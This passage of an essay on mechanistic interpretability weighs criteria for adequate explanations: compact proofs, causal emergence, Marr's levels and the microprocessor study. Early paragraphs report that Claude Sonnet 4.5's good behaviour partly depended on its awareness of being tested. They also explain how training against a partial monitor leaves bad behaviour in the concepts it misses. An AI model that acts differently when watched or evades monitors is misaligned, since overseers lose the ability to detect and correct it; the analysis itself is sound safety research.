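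This is a good argument that the labels will get better, and a map that included the connections would help with combinations too. The argument is less convincing as an answer to Nanda. Someone can fill in a crossword correctly and not notice that the first letters of the answers spell a message. The constraints between neighbouring words make each answer more certain, but they don't lead the solver to a pattern across all of them. Cammarata's remark about deception even supports the objection, since it implies that a harmful behaviour could be made of parts that nobody would think to call harmful.

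Much of this matters less to a researcher who only wants to find one worrying mechanism. One case is enough, and an intervention can confirm it. The experimenters who removed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested didn't need to explain the rest of the network to learn that its good behaviour depended partly on that awareness. An incomplete catalogue and a graph of one prompt on which the model behaved badly are both useful for this kind of work.

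A guarantee that a model contains no dangerous mechanism has to cover every part, every combination of parts and every input. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to reverse-engineer models completely. Rob Wiblin, summarising a July 2025 interview with him, wrote that picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should still help if developers combine it with other techniques. Suppose this means that a monitor covers 90% of concepts and detects each of those on 90% of occasions. It then has an 81% chance of detecting a given concept the first time the model uses it. Over many uses, the chance of detecting the concept at least once rises towards 90% but no higher, because the monitor never detects the concepts it doesn't cover. If developers also train the model against the monitor's alarms, any bad behaviour that survives is likely to depend on those uncovered concepts.

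A guarantee would require a proof about the weights rather than a record of past alarms, and proofs are hard even for very simple networks. Yip and colleagues knew the algorithm their modular-addition network used, but the error bounds they could prove from its weights alone were many times larger than the actual error.

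## What makes a level of description adequate

A researcher can describe the modular-addition network by its weights, by its neurons' phases or by the angles it adds, and all three descriptions can be accurate. Choosing among them requires a standard other than accuracy, and researchers don't agree on which standard to use.

### Criteria for a good explanation

Researchers usually judge explanations by the criteria in this table, and each tends to favour a different kind of description.

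| Criterion | Test | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness under intervention | Change a part and compare the effect with the prediction | Variables and subspaces |
| Completeness | Remove the same parts from the explanation and the network | Large circuits that include backups |
| Brevity | Count the parts, or the bits needed to specify them | Short lists of features, geometric rules |
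| Prediction | Try inputs that played no role in building the explanation | Algorithms and general laws |
| Control | Change the behaviour on purpose | Any part with a strong effect |

As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations*, a circuit can't always be faithful, complete and minimal at the same time. In GPT-2 small, for example, the backup name movers matter little until the main ones are gone. A complete circuit has to include them, while a short one would leave them out. The definition of minimality that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite avoids this conflict by allowing a component *v* in a circuit *C* if there is some set *K* of other components for which

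$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large, where *F* measures performance on the task. The backups qualify because removing them does matter once *K* contains the name movers.

Brevity also depends on what one counts. Suppose one sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of 1,000 latents and describes a state with 7 active ones, while another has a million and uses 6. The second description has fewer active latents, but specifying which ones are active takes about 110 bits, compared with about 57 for the first. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, scoring dictionaries by description length helps avoid unwanted feature splitting.

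An explanation can always become more accurate by adding exceptions for whatever it gets wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations to be *hard to vary*, which means that no small change to an explanation *E* would increase

$$hv(E) = \log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$$

where *x* is the observed data and *k* measures the explanation's complexity. If the logarithm has base 2 and *k* is in bits, an exception that takes 10 bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 1,024 times as probable. This would also count against the alignment maps that can fit any algorithm to a network, as long as *k* includes the complexity of the map.

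### How much detail a cause needs

Philosophers debated the right level of explanation long before interpretability research began. In *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), Putnam imagines a rigid board with a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A rigid cubic peg 15/16 of an inch wide fits through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches. Someone could predict this by calculating the path of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it hides the shapes and rigidity that matter. Elliott Sober replied in 1999 that the particle account is still an explanation, even if its details don't interest Putnam.

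In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo gave a more precise criterion: a cause should be *proportional* to its effect. A pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. Citing the triangle's scarlet colour as the cause is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, and citing only that it was coloured is too general, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue one. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red, which includes what made the difference and nothing more.

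James Woodward restated proportionality in terms of interventions. A good causal description should distinguish changes that would alter the effect from those that would not. In *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008), he discusses recordings from monkeys that intend to reach for a target. Many firing patterns can carry the same intention. If another of these patterns had occurred, the monkey would still have made the same reach, so the intention describes the cause better than the exact pattern does. In the modular-addition network, the neurons' exact phases are similarly too specific to explain the answer, since a fresh set of phases would give the same answer.

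But proportionality sometimes favours the finer description. If the pigeon pecks harder at scarlet than at crimson, "red" explains why it pecked, but we need "scarlet" to explain why it pecked so hard. Similarly, a detail in a language model may change the probability of a name without ever changing which name the model writes.

### Different questions and different parts

David Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels for understanding an information-processing system. The computational level specifies what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level specifies the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level specifies how the hardware physically realises them. A cash register adds prices because that gives the amount a customer owes. It could add them using decimal or binary digits, and with gears or transistors. Marr compared trying to understand vision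 by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

At the computational level, a network that does modular addition finds the remainder of a sum. At the algorithmic level, it adds angles, and at the implementation level, a layer of its neurons approximates an integral. Each level only partly determines the one below it. We can know that a network adds correctly without knowing whether it uses angles, and know that it uses angles without knowing how its neurons double them.

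Marr's levels are different questions about the same system, but philosophers who study mechanisms use "level" for the relation between a whole and its working parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give the example of a nerve cell. The cell's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit, but the firing has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real or more mechanistic than the other.

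Carl Craver's standard example is a mouse learning its way around a maze. Its hippocampus forms a map, which depends on changes in synapses, which depend on molecules. To explain what a synapse contributes, a researcher has to look up to the map as well as down to the molecules. William Bechtel calls this looking "down, around, and up". To explain an S-inhibition head in GPT-2 small, a researcher likewise has to look down to its weights, around to the heads that supply the position of the repeated name, and up to the task of choosing a name. This is a good argument against explaining parts in isolation, but it doesn't establish that an explanation must cover the whole network, because the relevant context may be a few dozen heads.

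### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how well someone understands a network, which these philosophical accounts lack. Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but this takes a lot of computation and no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of the inputs and still prove that its accuracy is at least a certain level. A better explanation should therefore allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

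The test used small transformers with one attention head and no MLP block. Each read four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The 151 networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head attended more to larger numbers and copied what it attended to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplied its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so with an input of 40, 39, 39 and 39, the 40 would get about 53% of the attention.

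A proof that checks every possible input has to cover 64⁴ cases, or about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is 50 and the last is 20. Roughly speaking, if the network is right when the other two are both 10 and when they are both 30, it must also be right when one is 10 and the other is 30. The proof then only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs check fewer combinations and assume the worst case for the rest.

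| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Fewer combinations | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Fewer combinations and a cheaper estimate of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation behind the proof is right. For the first proof, this is one score for each of 64 answers on each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ scores in total.

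The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Much of this loss comes from imperfect explanations. The networks only approximately follow the simple rule, and a proof has to allow for the most damage that everything the rule leaves out could do. For proofs of one type, the guarantee was higher for networks that followed the rule more closely, although the clearest trend explained only 41% of the variation. This is modest evidence that the guarantee measures faithfulness.

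Assuming the worst case becomes a serious problem when several approximations follow one another. Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately. The errors were small, but the guarantee had to allow for the worst way they could combine, which made it useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. Yip and colleagues later met the same difficulty with modular addition, where their error limits were loose.

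### What later proofs found

Compact proofs can also help compare rival explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues had said that such networks multiply matrices that stand for the rearrangements, while Dashiell Stander and colleagues had said that each neuron treats certain sets of rearrangements alike. Both groups had correctly described properties of individual neurons, but neither had worked out precisely how the neurons combine.

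Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either explanation. They then found a pattern that connects the neurons' weights and accounts for both earlier observations. With it, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. The guaranteed accuracy was zero for roughly half of the networks, which led them to inspect these and find that many did not fit the new explanation.

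Stander and colleagues tested their explanation by changing parts of the network, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network for which that explanation couldn't be right. A high guarantee is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than these interventions were. A low guarantee is weaker evidence against one, because the proof based on the explanation may use needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

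People wrote all these proofs for specific tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that represents several layers with one set of features. The proof approximates an MLP layer by treating the features separately, so one of its error terms measures how much they act jointly. In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at each neuron accounted on average for only 30% of the total size of the features' contributions. The errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, though the method gave useful limits for single MLP layers.

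But some of the apparent interaction came from the choice of features. The same researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on interaction, which raised the strongest feature's share from 30% to 60% while reconstructing the activations almost as well. In the middle layer, with one such penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance the full crosscoder recovered, up from 10%. So a proof that fails because the features interact is weak evidence that the network can't be explained part by part, until researchers have tried features chosen to interact less.

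The Alignment Research Center, which funded the original work on compact proofs, now aims for estimates rather than guarantees. Its *AlgZoo* treats an explanation of a trained network as a way to estimate the network's loss from its internal structure. Unlike a guarantee, an estimate doesn't have to assume that every error does as much damage as possible. It is useful if it is more accurate than the estimate obtained by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation, a goal the center set out in *Competing with sampling*.

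*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that takes less computation than sampling for networks with random weights. These networks haven't learned anything, so the result tests the mathematics of estimation rather than anyone's understanding of a learned algorithm. Trained networks are harder, and the researchers fully understand only the smallest of the three small ones discussed in *AlgZoo*.

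### When a coarse description scores higher

Compact proofs compare explanations, whereas *causal emergence* compares levels of description directly. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced a measure of it in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013). Suppose an experimenter sets a system to each of its *n* states equally often and records what state comes next. The *effective information* is the amount that the resulting state reveals about the one the experimenter chose:

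$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}(T_i \,\|\, \bar{T})$$

Here $T_i$ is the list of probabilities for what follows state *i*, $\bar{T}$ is the average of these lists, and $D_{KL}$ measures in bits how far $T_i$ differs from $\bar{T}$. The score is high if different states reliably lead to different results.

A system with four states is enough to show how a coarse description can win:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
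|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average of the four rows is 1/4 in every column. Each of the first three rows differs from it by log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and the last by log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The effective information is therefore (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits. If we group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call state 4 B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B, so the effective information is 1 bit. On this measure, the two-state description is causally more informative than the four-state one.

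The main criticism is that the comparison changes the experiment as well as the level of description. The experimenter chooses state 4 a quarter of the time in the detailed description, but half of the time in the coarse one, where it is called B. If the experimenter also chooses state 4 half of the time in the detailed description, and each of the other states a sixth of the time, all four rows differ from their weighted average by exactly 1 bit. The detailed description then scores 1 bit too, so the coarse one has no advantage. When the distributions match, a coarse description can never score higher, because grouping states cannot add information. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee made this dependence on the distribution central to their criticism in *Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory* (2022).

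Hoel argued in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017) that a good coarse description works like an efficient code, because it corresponds to a choice of interventions that sends more information through the system. This helps someone who wants predictable control, but it doesn't mean the coarse level has causal powers the detailed level lacks. The choice of distribution over interventions would matter even more in a neural network, since most possible activation states never occur on any real input.

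### A processor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested common neuroscience methods on a system whose organisation engineers already knew. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Its designers had divided it into recognisable parts, such as registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic.

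Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Roughly 45% made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games. A few affected only one game, so a careless researcher might have called some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". They thought it more likely that these transistors did something basic, such as adding digits, that mattered in only one game under these conditions. Some transistors' activity also varied with the brightness of the picture, although no transistor has the job of representing brightness.

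Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor is good evidence that labels and ablations can be accurate and still miss how a system is organised. It is weaker evidence for describing whole populations instead, because they also looked for patterns across all the transistors. They found some related to the processor's clock and to reading and writing memory, but these did not reveal the processor's overall design. The behaviours they studied were also very broad. Comparing programs that differed by a single instruction might have revealed much more, even with the same ablations.

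### Whether one level is required

Williams and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for one true decomposition of a network. They are *pluralists* about levels, which means they think different descriptions suit different purposes. They see feature splitting as a problem only for someone who expects a single correct set of features. They argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Barez and colleagues are more cautious and leave open whether to accept several valid interpretations or expect a unique one.

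Pluralism would be too permissive if any description that someone found useful counted as adequate. Hu and colleagues add rules for deciding what an experiment has established. Finding information in a part doesn't establish that the network uses that information. Showing that the network uses it doesn't establish what role the part plays, and knowing the roles of several parts doesn't establish how they depend on one another. Every conclusion also depends on the method of measurement.

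One example of a dependence between parts comes from mice that must wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity on both sides of a motor area of the brain predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, activity didn't recover before the wait ended. The results suggest that the two sides are partly redundant modules that can restore each other's activity, which labels for individual cells would not have revealed.

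*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* moves much further from individual parts. It looks for laws about a few large-scale quantities, such as the power laws that predict a network's loss from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Another such quantity is sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. In one direction with curvature λ, the loss is approximately λ*w*²/2, and a training step with learning rate η changes the distance *w* from the minimum to

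$$w' = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w$$

With a learning rate η of 0.1, each training step multiplies *w* by −0.9 if the curvature is 19 and by −1.1 if it is 21, so *w* shrinks in magnitude in the first case and grows in the second. The boundary is 2/η, or 20. When researchers train typical networks on all their data at once, the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss, tends to rise to about this value and stay there. A list of neurons wouldn't make this law easier to see, though the law can't explain why a model writes "Mary". The paper compares such laws to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology, and it predicts that all three will be necessary.

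So adequacy seems to depend on the question. To change how the modular-addition network handles one frequency, a researcher needs to know which neurons work at that frequency. To explain why different phases would work just as well, the researcher needs the integral. Even questions about the same property can differ in whether they have a local answer. If a network reports whether an odd number of 20 units are on, flipping the seventh unit always changes the output, whatever the state of the other units, but working out the output itself requires the states of all 20.

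Some levels of description are better than others. Once researchers have fixed the question, the descriptions they allow, the error they accept and the length they can manage, whether an account in terms of single units can succeed is a matter of fact. The claim that explanation requires one particular level makes sense only for a given set of these choices. It can be true of one behaviour and false of another in the same network, and a researcher can refute it by finding a description at a different level that answers the same question equally well.
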